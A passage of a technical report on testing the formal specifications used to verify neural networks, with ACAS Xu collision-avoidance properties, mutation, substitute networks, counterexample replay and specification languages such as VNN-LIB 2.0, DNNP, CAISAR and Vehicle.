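| Mutation (small deliberate changes to the specification) | One full verifier run per change, and time to interpret the results | Properties that are weaker than people assume |
| Replaying counterexamples | Access to the deployed system | Wrong normalization, input order or network file |
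| A second specification | Writing each property twice | Misreadings of the requirement |

### Specification errors in verified software

The evidence that such tests find real errors comes from ordinary software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three verified systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the systems to the network and disk, three in the verification tools, and two in the specifications.

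One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the broken server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee. The test exposed a difference between the specification and what many users would expect, but people still had to decide whether it was a mistake.

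Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 specifications in *IronSpec*, six of them from open-source systems that their developers had already verified. They found ten bugs, with at least one in each of the six systems, and the developers confirmed all ten.

A script of about 300 lines found half of these bugs without running a verifier. It lists the inputs and outputs that a specification mentions and warns about any left unconstrained. A similar script for VNN-LIB would list the inputs that can take any permitted value and the outputs that no constraint mentions. For property 1 of ACAS Xu, the list would contain the two angles and every score except the one for clear of conflict (COC), and this matches the requirement. If the list for property 3 contained any score, the file would be missing a comparison.

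### Labelled examples

Each example consists of an input in real-world values, the network's decision, and a domain expert's judgement of that decision. The expert should label the examples without seeing the file. The assessor then converts each input to network values, chooses scores that produce the decision, and evaluates every constraint in the file. If all of them are true, the example is a violation according to the file.

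The table below applies this to property 3, using labels that an aviation expert might give. The intruder is directly ahead in every row.

| Encounter | Advisory | Expert's label | Result from the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,650 feet, heading 3.12, both aircraft at 1,000 feet per second | COC | Unacceptable | Violation |
| The same encounter | Weak right | Acceptable | No violation |
| The same, but heading −3.12 | COC | Unacceptable | No violation |
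| The same as the first, but at 1,400 feet | COC | Unacceptable | No violation |
| The same as the first, but both aircraft at 700 feet per second | COC | Unacceptable | No violation |
| 1,650 feet, heading 0, intruder pulling away at 1,100 feet per second | COC | Acceptable | No violation |

The expert and the file disagree on three of the six rows. One is the row with the negative heading, which falls into the gap at π described earlier. The other two arise because the file sets a minimum distance and speed, while the requirement in words doesn't. These limits may be deliberate, and another property may cover the encounters they exclude. If not, the assessor has examples of dangerous advice that a proof of property 3 doesn't rule out.

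The most informative examples are just inside and just outside each limit. Property 3 has seven limits that came from a person's reading of the requirement: two on distance, two on the angle, one on the heading and one on each speed. These limits need 14 examples, and another six can test the output constraint, with one bad output, four that are only just good, and a tie. An expert can reasonably label all 20, and a script can evaluate them without running the network.

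Tests of a specification need to include examples of both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 21 tests for ten faulty specifications of a program that sorts numbers. Some faults showed up only in tests with outputs that the specification should reject, and others only in tests with outputs it should accept. Together the tests exposed every fault, but two exposed none because their cases were too easy.

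One typical faulty specification required the output to be in ascending order but did not require it to contain the same numbers as the input. Given 42, 1 and 500, a program could return only 42 and 500 and still satisfy it. Checking the specification against an example with that output exposes the fault immediately.

These tests take less work for a neural network property than they did for Goldweber and colleagues, who had to prove each test with a verification tool. About 30 percent of the 70 tests they wrote for small specifications needed extra proof steps. To test a VNN-LIB file on one concrete example, the assessor only has to compare numbers.

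Software can also generate examples at random, a technique called property-based testing. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the research blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that this technique flagged about 10 percent of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. For ACAS Xu, the generator would have to concentrate on inputs near the limits, since random inputs almost never satisfy the precondition of property 3.

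### Substitute networks

Another way to test a specification is to replace the network with one whose behaviour is known. For property 3, the assessor can take an ACAS Xu network, set all the weights in its final layer to zero, and set that layer's biases to five chosen scores. The modified network returns those five scores for every input but still works with the original specification file.

The assessor needs two of these. A network that always returns the earlier bad output, (1, 4, 2, 5, 3), always advises COC. The verifier must refute it by returning "sat". A network that always returns the good output, (2, 4, 1, 5, 3), always advises weak right, and the verifier must return "unsat". The table shows what happens with a correct file and with five faulty ones:

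| Specification file | Always COC (should be "sat") | Always weak right (should be "unsat") |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | sat | unsat |
| Output constraint not negated | unsat | sat |
| "Or" written for "and" | sat | sat |
| Highest score confused with lowest | unsat | unsat |
| Empty precondition | unsat | unsat |
| Distance limits left in feet | sat | unsat |

The two networks together expose every fault except the last, unconverted distances. That fault makes the file cover the wrong region, which the networks don't detect because a constant network gives the same answer in every region.

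To detect a misplaced region, the assessor needs a network whose answer depends on the input. One layer is enough. Suppose the network returns the scores

(t − X0, 1, 0, 1, 1).

COC then has the lowest score, or ties for it, exactly when X0 is at least t. If t is the network value for 1,810 feet, about −0.29839, the network advises COC only at 1,810 feet or more. Property 3 covers distances only up to 1,800 feet, so the verifier must return "unsat". If t is the network value for 1,790 feet, about −0.29872, the last ten feet of the region contain violations and the verifier must return "sat".

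These networks also expose normalization errors. If the distance limits are still in feet, the result is "sat" for both networks, because 1,500 is far above either threshold. If a script has normalized the limits twice, the result is "unsat" for both. The assessor should again take the constants for t from the training code, not from the specification.

The same approach works for the heading. A network with the scores (X2 + 0.49338, 1, 0, 1, 1) advises COC whenever the intruder's heading is −3.10 or less, so it gives the worst possible advice in half of the nearly head-on encounters. The network still passes the published property 3, which covers only headings of 3.10 or more, although anyone reading the requirement would expect the verifier to refute it.

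Substitute networks can also show that a whole set of properties is too weak. The network that always advises weak right passes properties 1 to 4. Its COC score corresponds to about 755 points, well below the limit of 1,500 in property 1, and is neither the highest score, which property 2 forbids, nor the lowest, which properties 3 and 4 forbid. Kaulen and colleagues report that VNN-COMP checks these four properties on all 45 networks but properties 5 to 10 on only one network each. For at least 39 of the networks, this substitute would therefore pass every property the competition checks.

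Goldweber and colleagues found the same weakness in working software. The specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, would accept a server that always returned an error. In a verified encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the encryption function could return a single zero byte for any message and still meet its specification. Both programs behaved properly, but their proofs did not rule out useless replacements. For ACAS Xu, the remedy is to add a property that requires COC in some encounters, as property 6 does, and to check it on every network it applies to.

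A network that always gives the bad answer also tests the scripts around the verifier. Fonseca and colleagues found that IronFleet's build tool could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. The tool read a message with an error count of zero and ignored the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. The assessor should therefore run the bad network through the same script as the real ones, preferably in the same batch, because such a crash can be temporary, for instance when a computer runs out of memory.

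Fonseca and colleagues also broke working programs with a tool that disables pieces of code at random, to test whether verification would then fail. For three IronFleet functions, the tool switched off the handling of duplicate requests in a way that still passed verification. This took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third.

A neural network is easy to damage in a way that tests the specification. Subtracting a constant from the COC score in the final layer makes the network advise COC more often. If the verifier still returns "unsat" for property 3 after a very large subtraction, the specification or the scripts must be wrong. The smallest subtraction that changes the verdict equals the narrowest margin by which the best-scoring turn beats COC anywhere in the region.

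### Mutation

In specification mutation, the assessor keeps the real network and makes one small change to the specification, such as reversing a comparison, moving a limit or deleting a constraint. The assessor then runs the verifier again and, if the verdict stays the same, has to work out why.

Some changes can't affect an "unsat" verdict. If the changed file describes only some of the violations in the original, and the original has none, the changed file has none either. Goldweber and colleagues discard such changes automatically. They also discard changes that make the specification vacuous, and rerun the full proof only for the rest. Applied to property 3, this gives:

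| Change to the file | Violations described | Meaning of an unchanged "unsat" |
|---|---|---|
| Y0 ≤ Y1 becomes Y0 < Y1 | Fewer | None, because the result is certain in advance |
| Maximum distance rises from 1,800 to 3,600 feet | More | The network also avoids COC at the longer distances |
| Minimum intruder speed removed | More | The network also avoids COC for slower intruders |
| Minimum heading removed | More | The network avoids COC even when the intruder is flying away |
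| Y0 ≤ Y2 removed | More | Weak right is never the only turn that beats COC |

Reversing Y0 ≤ Y2 to Y0 ≥ Y2 doesn't need a separate run, because it gives the same verdict as removing the comparison. Every output that satisfies the other three comparisons also satisfies Y0 ≤ Y2 or Y0 ≥ Y2. Since the original file has no violations, any violation that appears when the comparison is removed must satisfy Y0 ≥ Y2, so it also appears when the comparison is reversed.

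When a change turns "unsat" into "sat", the new counterexample is a case that the original limit excluded. Suppose that raising the maximum distance produces an encounter in which the network advises COC at 2,500 feet. If the two aircraft were flying head-on at 1,000 feet per second each, they would meet in 1.25 seconds. The assessor should ask an engineer why the property stops at 1,800 feet.

An unchanged "unsat" has several possible explanations. The precondition may be empty, so that no change to the output constraint makes a difference. Deleting all four comparisons gives the witness query, which shows whether it is empty. The limit may serve no purpose. Or the network may do better than the property requires. This is harmless for the network under review, but a retrained network could lose the extra safety and still pass. If the requirement calls for the stronger behaviour, the assessor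 should ask for the stronger property.

Without the heading limit, "unsat" would be surprising. A faster intruder flying away from the ownship is no threat, so a good network should sometimes advise COC. An "unsat" result may mean that the network never advises COC at any short distance, or that the file doesn't describe the region people think it does.

The main drawback is running time. For property 3, the assessor can widen seven limits to the end of the permitted range and remove four output comparisons, which makes 11 changes. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property in 2025. At that limit, the 11 runs take at most about 21 minutes for one network and 15 hours for the 42 networks on which property 3 holds. A run that times out provides no evidence either way.

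Interpreting the results also takes time, because many can be false alarms. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber and colleagues generated 540 changes in parts of three real systems. After filtering, 25 remained, and 13 of those were false alarms. The paper's overall rate is lower, 13 of 61, because it includes 36 changes from small specifications, nearly all with known bugs, and none of those were false alarms. The other 12 changes in the real systems led the researchers to bugs in two of them. They found the one in daisy-nfsd within one to two hours of first looking at the code. These proofs concern ordinary programs, some with more than 10,000 lines of code and proof, so the rate of false alarms may be quite different for a short VNN-LIB file.

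Correcting a specification can make a proof fail even when the correction is right. The same researchers found three bugs in the specification of QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on the next block in a blockchain. Two made the specification too weak, and the third hid their effect by restricting the attacker too much. When the researchers fixed the third bug, the safety proof failed, and they could construct an attack that the specification allowed. In a neural network specification, an input region that is too small can similarly hide an output limit that is too strict. The assessor should therefore repeat all the tests after each correction.

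### Replaying counterexamples

A counterexample from a verifier is a list of network values. Running it through the deployed system, including the code that prepares the inputs, shows whether the specification and the system agree about what those values mean. This takes four steps:

1. Convert the counterexample to real-world values with the constants used in the specification, then give these values to the deployed preprocessing. If its output differs from the original counterexample, the normalization constants or the order of the inputs don't match.
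2. Run the preprocessed input through the deployed network. If the scores differ from the verifier's by more than a rounding error, the verifier may have loaded another network file or may contain a bug.
3. Apply the deployed rule for choosing an advisory. If the result isn't one that the requirement forbids, the output constraint is probably wrong.
4. Show the encounter and the advisory to a domain expert. If the expert finds the advice acceptable, the property may be at fault, as property 2 was.

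For example, suppose the specification and the deployed system both subtract 650 from ownship speed, but the specification then divides by 1,200 and the deployed system divides by 1,100. The verifier returns a counterexample with a normalized speed of 0.275, which the specification's constants convert back to 980 feet per second. The deployed preprocessing converts 980 to 0.3. This mismatch reveals the wrong divisor, even though the verifier and its counterexample are both correct for the specification as written.

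The competition has a narrower version of this check. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues took the inputs from each reported counterexample and recalculated the outputs with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, instead of relying on the verifier's outputs. This can catch a verifier that claims a false violation. But the check starts with network values and skips preprocessing, so a counterexample from a file with missing normalization would pass.

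The replay should use the deployed hardware and software because rounding can differ between machines. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks that divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger result. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. ACAS Xu networks don't use SoftSign, but their sums also involve rounding.

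An "unsat" verdict comes with no counterexample to replay. The assessor can instead replay one from a mutated specification file or a substitute network, or replay an input that satisfies the precondition. Any of these will test the first step, where normalization errors appear.

### A second specification

The most expensive test is to have another person write the specification from the requirement alone. The assessor can then search for a case that is a violation in one version but not in the other. If A and B are the two descriptions of a violation, the searches are for an input x and an output y such that

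A(x, y) and not B(x, y), or B(x, y) and not A(x, y).

The output y can be any five scores, so the search doesn't involve a network. The descriptions for ACAS Xu contain only simple comparisons, so a general-purpose logic solver such as Z3 can search them easily. If neither search finds anything, the two versions are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns a specific encounter and a set of scores, and the expert can decide which version is right.

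For property 3, a second writer might reasonably cover headings of −3.10 or less as well as 3.10 or more. The solver would then return a case such as an intruder at 1,650 feet with a heading of −3.12 and a network that advises COC. Both specifications might get "unsat" on the current networks, so comparing verdicts would not reveal this difference.

The comparison works only if the two writers don't share their mistakes. If both copy the normalization constants from the same repository, any error in those constants will appear in both versions. The writers can also misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. For a similar reason, Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers who didn't write a specification build the tests for it.

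Two versions can also differ for less interesting reasons, such as their writers having different ideas of what a specification is. *Research Report* (2024), which describes introducing formal verification to smart contract developers, identifies three popular views on this among experienced developers. The writers should therefore agree beforehand on which situations the specification has to cover, but not on any numbers. Because this test takes extra work, it makes sense to save it for properties that passed and that the safety argument depends on.

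### Why a second verifier is not enough

Running a second verifier on the same file takes much less work than writing a second specification, but it can only expose errors in the verifiers. Two sound verifiers that finish must give the same verdict whether the file is right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that the file matches the requirement.

It isn't even conclusive evidence that the verifiers are right. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and right answers at the inputs around them. They then discarded any of these planted violations that a strong automated search could find, which left 206 violations in 26 networks. A verifier that claims to have proved the property in any of these cases must contain a bug.

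On one network with nine planted violations, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the winner and runner-up of the 2025 competition, each wrongly reported proving all nine cases in at least one mode. Both relied on a software library that incorrectly treated two settings of an averaging layer as always equal. Anyone who had used NeuralSAT to confirm a result from α,β-CROWN would have been falsely reassured. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

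The version of Marabou from the 2023 competition also failed, reporting proofs in 19 of 20 cases on a vision transformer, a type of image network. In that year's competition, it had reported a proof for every case in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other participant had found a counterexample. The organisers later found that those proofs were unsound.

None of the tested verifiers made a false claim on the fully connected networks, the same type as ACAS Xu. This is mildly reassuring, but only 31 of the planted violations were in such networks.

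### Benchmarks with known answers

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which every case has a violation. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, translates 100 logical formulas into small networks. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the proposer knew in advance which ones, so the right verdict was known for each network.

A verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. If verifiers disagree and nobody supplies a working counterexample, the "unsat" verdict stands. Kaulen and colleagues mention that future competitions could use known answers to settle the result, which suggests that the 2025 scoring relied on counterexamples alone. In that case, a false proof would have received no penalty unless a participant found the violation.

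α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results in the main track. For an assessor, this means that no other participant produced a valid counterexample to one of its proofs. Even without SobolBox, the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples rose from 7 to 58 when the organisers allowed their small tolerance for rounding.

Tests with known answers have also exposed problems in tools that check a network's program code instead of its ONNX file. These tools can account for rounding, which makes them attractive for safety-critical systems. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and an incorrect one in 3 percent, so roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong. An assessor who receives a proof from such a tool should first ask how it performs on known cases of similar size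 with the same kinds of layer.

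## Specification languages that remove manual translation

Many of the mistakes in earlier sections happen when a person converts real-world limits into network values or negates a property by hand. Newer languages leave some of this work to software. VNN-LIB 2.0 is still a query format, but a tool can check whether a file is well formed before any verifier runs. DNNP (the property language of DNNV), CAISAR's extension of the WhyML language, and Vehicle let people write the property itself, and their tools generate the query from it.

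| Language | Input normalization | Units and scaling | Inverted output constraint | Vacuous precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | The writer converts the bounds | The writer converts the limits | The writer negates the property | No check |
| DNNP | The property shows the formula and constants | Input limits can stay in real-world values, without units | DNNV negates the property | No check |
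| CAISAR | The property shows the formula, and CAISAR adds it to the network | All limits can stay in real-world values, without units | CAISAR negates the property | No check |
| Vehicle | The property shows the formula, and the compiler converts the bounds | All limits can stay in real-world values, without units | The compiler negates the property | No automatic check, but the writer can ask for a witness |

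### What VNN-LIB 2.0 rejects

A VNN-LIB 2.0 file gives its version number, then declares the networks, then lists `assert` lines much like those of version 1.0. Without the version line, ACAS Xu property 1 could look like this, for an ONNX file whose inputs and outputs each form one row of five numbers:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))

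(assert (and (>= X[0,0]  0.6)  (<= X[0,0]  0.67986)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -0.5)  (<= X[0,1]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] -0.5)  (<= X[0,2]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3]  0.45) (<= X[0,3]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,4] -0.5)  (<= X[0,4] -0.45)))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 3.991))
```

Each declaration gives a name, a number type and a shape. Roy and colleagues define typing rules that a file has to satisfy, and further rules that compare the declarations with the ONNX file. The table applies these rules to some mistakes in the file above:

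| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| `X[0,5]` instead of `X[0,4]` | Rejected, because the row has no sixth number |
| `X[4]` instead of `X[0,4]` | Rejected, because the shape has two dimensions |
| A comparison between a 32-bit and a 16-bit number | Rejected, even though the conversion would be safe |
| Six inputs in the declaration, five in the ONNX file | Rejected when the verifier loads both files |
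| 0.4125 instead of 0.45 (wrong divisor) | Accepted |
| `<=` instead of `>=` in the last line | Accepted |
| `X[0,3]` and `X[0,4]` swapped | Accepted |
| `X[0,0]` at least 0.6 and at most 0.5 | Accepted |
| One of the other 44 ACAS Xu networks | Accepted, because all have the same shape |

The rules catch mistakes that would make the file meaningless. A file with any of the last five mistakes has a clear meaning that doesn't match the requirement.

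Type checking can catch one scaling mistake. If an image network takes whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and the writer enters a bound of 0.5 from the 0–1 scale, the checker can reject the bound because 0.5 isn't an integer. It would still accept bounds of 0 and 1, and it can't catch the mistake if the network stores its pixels as decimals.

Version 2.0 also allows networks with several inputs, which the verifier matches to the ONNX file by order. If a network takes an image and a short list of data about it, declaring them in the wrong order causes an error because their shapes differ. But suppose an exporter gives ACAS Xu two single-number inputs, first the ownship's speed and then the intruder's. If a writer declares `intruder_speed` before `ownship_speed`, the file still passes the type check because both inputs have the same shape, and every speed limit applies to the wrong aircraft.

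The descriptive names make this harder to notice, because a reader is likely to trust them. Roy and colleagues don't require the names to match those in the ONNX file, so that people can re-export a network without rewriting its queries. After every export, an assessor therefore has to list the ONNX file's inputs in order and compare them with the declarations.

The grammar includes addition and multiplication, so a writer can keep the real-world limits in the file. The first distance bound could be written as `(>= (+ (* 60261.0 X[0,0]) 19791.091) 55947.691)`. A reviewer can then compare 55947.691 directly with the requirement and see both normalization constants. Not every verifier will accept this form, but VNNLIB-Python, a library for reading VNN-LIB files, can simplify such expressions and convert a file to the format of earlier competitions.

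### Number types and formal meaning

An assessor can see from the number type which arithmetic a proof should cover. With `float32`, the query covers the rounded 32-bit numbers the network runs on. With `real`, the writer explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as exact and accepts that the result may be unsound for the running system. Roy and colleagues included this option because many existing verifiers already do this silently. A file must use `real` for all of its declarations or for none.

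The formal meaning also confirms that, as noted earlier, the output constraints describe a violation. The writer therefore still has to negate the property, and a tool can't check whether they did.

Roy and colleagues wrote out the whole standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, to make sure that the standard's parts are consistent. Slips are easy to miss in a written standard. For example, the typing rule in their paper for networks with the same structure but different weights ends with the keyword for identical networks. The Agda version doesn't guarantee that tools follow the standard, because most tools will probably use the accompanying C++ parser and type checker, which is a separate program.

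Support for VNN-LIB 2.0 is growing, but assessors can't assume that a recent file uses it. Before the 2026 competition, Roy and colleagues wrote that it would include VNN-LIB 2.0 benchmarks and that several leading verifier teams had promised support. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), names VNN-LIB as the specification format in its abstract but doesn't give a version there. The VNN-LIB Solver Database installs each registered verifier and records which features the verifier reports supporting. The version line in a file is the best evidence of which version that file uses.

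### Writing the normalization in DNNP

A DNNP property is a short Python program. In DNNV's example for property 3, the writer lists the lower and upper bounds in feet, radians and feet per second, followed by the means and ranges. Two lines of code then normalize the bounds. The property holds if, for every input between them, the advisory with the lowest score isn't number 0 (COC).

This removes ten hand calculations and lets a reviewer see every constant. It also removes the hand-written negation, since the writer states the wanted behaviour. But the real-world and normalized bounds are both ordinary lists of five numbers, so if the writer puts `x_min` in the last line instead of `x_min_normalized`, Python raises no error and the property is missing the normalization.

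The method also works only because ACAS Xu normalizes each input separately. Suppose a similar network took the difference between the two speeds as a single input. Property 1 covers ownship speeds from 1,145 to 1,200 and intruder speeds from 0 to 60, so the difference runs from 1,085 to 1,200. If the writer applied the subtraction to the two lists of bounds, as in the DNNV example, the lower bound would be 1,145 − 0 = 1,145 and the upper bound would be 1,200 − 60 = 1,140. No input can be at least 1,145 and at most 1,140, so the property would hold for every network.

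### Building the normalization into the network with CAISAR

WhyML is the language of Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. Alberti and colleagues extended it with networks and vectors for CAISAR. Their version of property 1 is a small function that takes the five real-world values. Its `requires` lines specify that the input is valid and the intruder is distant and slow. The function normalizes the input, runs the network, and converts the COC score back to its original scale. Its `ensures` line specifies that the result is at most 1,500.

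CAISAR builds a new network file instead of converting the limits for the verifier. In this file, extra operators pick out each of the five inputs, normalize it, and join the results before the original network runs. Further operators convert the output. The verifier can then work directly with 55,947.691 feet and a score of 1,500. CAISAR can also handle the speed difference in the previous example by adding the subtraction to the network.

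Alberti and colleagues compared the two approaches on all ten ACAS Xu properties, each with one network. They ran every property in its usual normalized form and again in real-world values:

| Verifier | Normalized inputs | Real-world inputs |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 8 proved, 2 counterexamples | 6 proved, 1 counterexample, 3 crashes |
| PyRAT | 6 proved, 4 timeouts | 2 proved, 8 timeouts |
| maraboupy (Marabou's Python interface) | 6 proved, 2 counterexamples (one of them false), 2 timeouts | None proved, false counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 |

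Marabou crashed on all ten properties with real-world inputs because it doesn't support the operator that joins the five inputs. nnenum's crashes came from a known bug in the code that reads ONNX files.

The extra operators slowed PyRAT down. It proved property 4 in 25 seconds with normalized inputs, but had no answer after about four minutes with real-world inputs. nnenum slowed down much less, taking 9 seconds instead of 6 on property 9. Alberti and colleagues explain that CAISAR handles the inputs one at a time, while verifiers work best on whole blocks of numbers. Folding the normalization into the first layer's weights, as described earlier, should avoid this slowdown because it adds no operators.

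The results give some evidence that CAISAR translates the properties correctly. nnenum finished both versions of seven properties and PyRAT finished both versions of two, and each time the two versions got the same verdict. nnenum also proved properties 4, 5 and 9 with real-world inputs, so the false counterexamples to those properties probably came from maraboupy. Alberti and colleagues found that Marabou and maraboupy don't support the same operators, and reported this to Marabou's developers.

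The false counterexample with normalized inputs was for property 10, which Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum all proved. During that run, maraboupy printed warnings about floating-point arithmetic, which may explain the error.

A better specification language can expose bugs in verifiers because it produces networks with operators that the verifiers' developers tested less. A false proof caused by such a bug would be much harder to notice than a false counterexample.

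The verifier also checks an edited copy of the network instead of the deployed file. This is reasonable when the deployed system normalizes its inputs in separate code, because the copy then covers more of the system than the original network does. But the operators added to the copy come from the specification, so the assessor still has to compare them with the deployed code.

CAISAR also lets people write properties that current verifiers can't prove. When Alberti and colleagues required the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 on every valid input, all the verifiers they tried timed out.

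### Property 1 in Vehicle

Vehicle leaves the network unchanged and converts the property. In the style of the Vehicle tutorial, property 1 could look like this:

```
cocScore x = (normAcasXu x ! clearOfConflict) * 373.95 + 7.5189

property1 = forall x .
  validInput x and
  x ! distanceToIntruder >= 55947.691 and
  x ! speed              >= 1145 and
  x ! intruderSpeed      <= 60
  => cocScore x <= 1500
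```

Here `x` is the list of five real-world values, and `!` picks one number from a list. `validInput` adds the limits of the permitted range. `normAcasXu` normalizes `x` and then runs the network.

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how the compiler turns such a property into queries. For property 1, it works as follows:

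1. It negates the property. "Every input that satisfies the precondition has a score of at most 1,500" becomes "some input satisfies the precondition and has a score above 1,500".
2. It creates variables for the network's own inputs and outputs, X0 to X4 and Y0 to Y4, and records how the inputs depend on the real-world values. For distance, X0 = (x0 − 19,791.091) / 60,261.
3. It solves these equations for the real-world values, so x0 = 60,261 × X0 + 19,791.091.
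4. It substitutes the solutions into every condition. The distance limit becomes 60,261 × X0 + 19,791.091 ≥ 55,947.691, or X0 ≥ 0.6. The other conditions become X3 ≥ 0.45, X4 ≤ −0.45 and Y0 > 3.9911.
5. If the property runs the network several times on the same input, it merges the copies into one.
6. It writes the query and records that the property holds only if the answer is "unsat".

These limits match the ones calculated by hand in earlier sections. The verifier gets a query of the usual form and an unmodified network, so it shouldn't slow down as PyRAT did with CAISAR's version.

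Property 1 uses the network only once, so step 5 has no effect on it. In property 3, the tutorial compares the COC score with each of the other four, and each comparison runs the network twice. Without merging, the verifier would analyse eight copies of the same network.

### A property that links inputs and outputs

The conversion is harder to do by hand when an output limit depends on the inputs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, give the example of a network that steers a car in a crosswind. Its inputs are the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, x and y, and its output is a change in velocity. To keep the car on the road, the network must satisfy this condition whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25:

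−1.25 < output + 2x − y < 1.25.

The network takes readings scaled from the interval −4 to 4 onto the interval 0 to 1, so x = 8 × X0 − 4 and y = 8 × X1 − 4. After substitution, the middle part becomes Y0 + 16 × X0 − 8 × X1 − 4. A violation is either at most −1.25 or at least 1.25, so the compiler writes two queries, with these output constraints:

- 16 × X0 − 8 × X1 + Y0 ≤ 2.75
- −16 × X0 + 8 × X1 − Y0 ≤ −5.25

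Neither 2.75 nor 5.25 appears in the requirement, so a reviewer with only the queries would have to work backwards to find their meaning. Someone writing the queries could easily make a sign error or require both violations at once. In Vehicle, the reviewer checks the original condition with its limit of 1.25.

### Why ten properties become 42 queries

Daggitt and colleagues report that their compiler turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in an average of 0.470 seconds on a laptop processor. The number of queries follows from the negation rules given earlier, if the compiler writes a separate query for each alternative in an "or":

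| Property | What counts as a violation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | A single combination of conditions | 1 each |
| 7 | Strong left has the lowest score, or strong right does | 2 |
| 5, 9 and 10 | Any of four other advisories beats the required one | 4 each |
| 6 | The same, with the intruder on either side | 8 |
| 8 | Any of four advisories beats COC, and any of four beats weak left | 16 |

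The total of 4 + 2 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42 matches the reported number. Property 8 is the hardest to write by hand. It allows either COC or weak left, so a violation needs one advisory that beats COC and one that beats weak left, with four possibilities for each. Vehicle also combines the verdicts, so users don't have to remember that property 8 is proved only if all 16 queries return "unsat".

Daggitt and colleagues compiled robustness and monotonicity properties for networks with 100 to 6,000 inputs and found that compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs. This growth rate depends on the compiler solving for a whole image at once. When they made the compiler solve for every pixel separately, robustness properties became impractical to compile even for fairly small networks.

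The same paper shows how easy it is to make mistakes in hand-written VNN-LIB. One of its example queries has a misplaced bracket that leaves a comparison with only one side. Another puts the comparison signs between the two sides, although the VNN-LIB 2.0 grammar requires them before both sides. A parser that follows the standard would reject both queries.

### Properties that the compiler can't translate

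One of the compiler's two main restrictions is that it rejects properties that mix "for every" and "there is" in a way that a single kind of query can't express. For example, checking "for every distant intruder, there is an ownship speed at which the network advises COC" requires finding a speed for each intruder, but a verifier can only search for one input at a time. CAISAR doesn't directly support such properties either.

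Vehicle must also be able to work out the real-world values from the network's inputs. It uses a solver for linear equations, so it can do this for ordinary normalization but not for a network that takes inputs such as the sine and cosine of an angle. Those inputs would be a sensible design for ACAS Xu, because headings just on either side of π would have nearly equal sines and cosines, without the jump that leaves a gap in property 3. CAISAR also allows only simple arithmetic, so it wouldn't handle this design either.

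The network that takes the difference between two speeds is a less clear case. One difference isn't enough to recover two speeds, so the published algorithm would stop with an error. In their overview of Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues say the tool also uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable that appears only in inequalities. That method could translate this property.

When Vehicle rejects a property, it reports where the problem is, which is useful because some of the example specifications are over 300 lines long. For an assessor, an error is much better than a query that doesn't quite match the property. But the writer may then simplify the property until it compiles, so the assessor should ask whether this happened.

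### Mistakes that a high-level language accepts

A writer can still make mistakes in Vehicle, though most are easier to find in its short specifications. Vehicle's type checker rejects an index of 5 for a list of five values, and a list of means with only four entries. But it doesn't distinguish real-world inputs from normalized ones, because the tutorial defines `UnnormalisedInput` as another name for `Input`. If the writer calls `acasXu x` instead of `normAcasXu x`, the specification still compiles, but without normalizing the input.

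Negation is safer because the compiler always completes it, but the writer can still omit `not` from property 3, which would then require COC in every head-on encounter.

Ties cause a subtler problem in the tutorial, which defines the lowest score as one strictly lower than all the others. Its version of property 3 therefore accepts the broken network described earlier, which gives every advisory the same score. The definition looks natural in Vehicle, and a reviewer would have to think about ties to question it.

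The compiler also accepts an empty precondition. A writer can test for one by adding a property that starts with `exists` instead of `forall`:

```
witness1 = exists x .
  validInput x and
  x ! distanceToIntruder >= 55947.691 and
  x ! speed              >= 1145 and
  x ! intruderSpeed      <= 60 and
  (cocScore x <= 1500 or cocScore x > 1500)
```

The last line is true for every score. It is there because the published algorithm recovers `x` from the network's inputs, so the property has to use the network. If this property holds, some input satisfies the precondition. It is better to define the precondition once and use it in both properties, so that no one corrects one copy and forgets the other.

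### No physical units

None of these languages tracks physical units. VNN-LIB 2.0 records only the number type and shape. DNNP uses ordinary Python lists of numbers. CAISAR's basic types include whole numbers, decimals and text, but no units such as feet. In Vehicle, the network's inputs are a list of real numbers, and the tutorial mentions units only in its comments, which wrongly give the units as metres.

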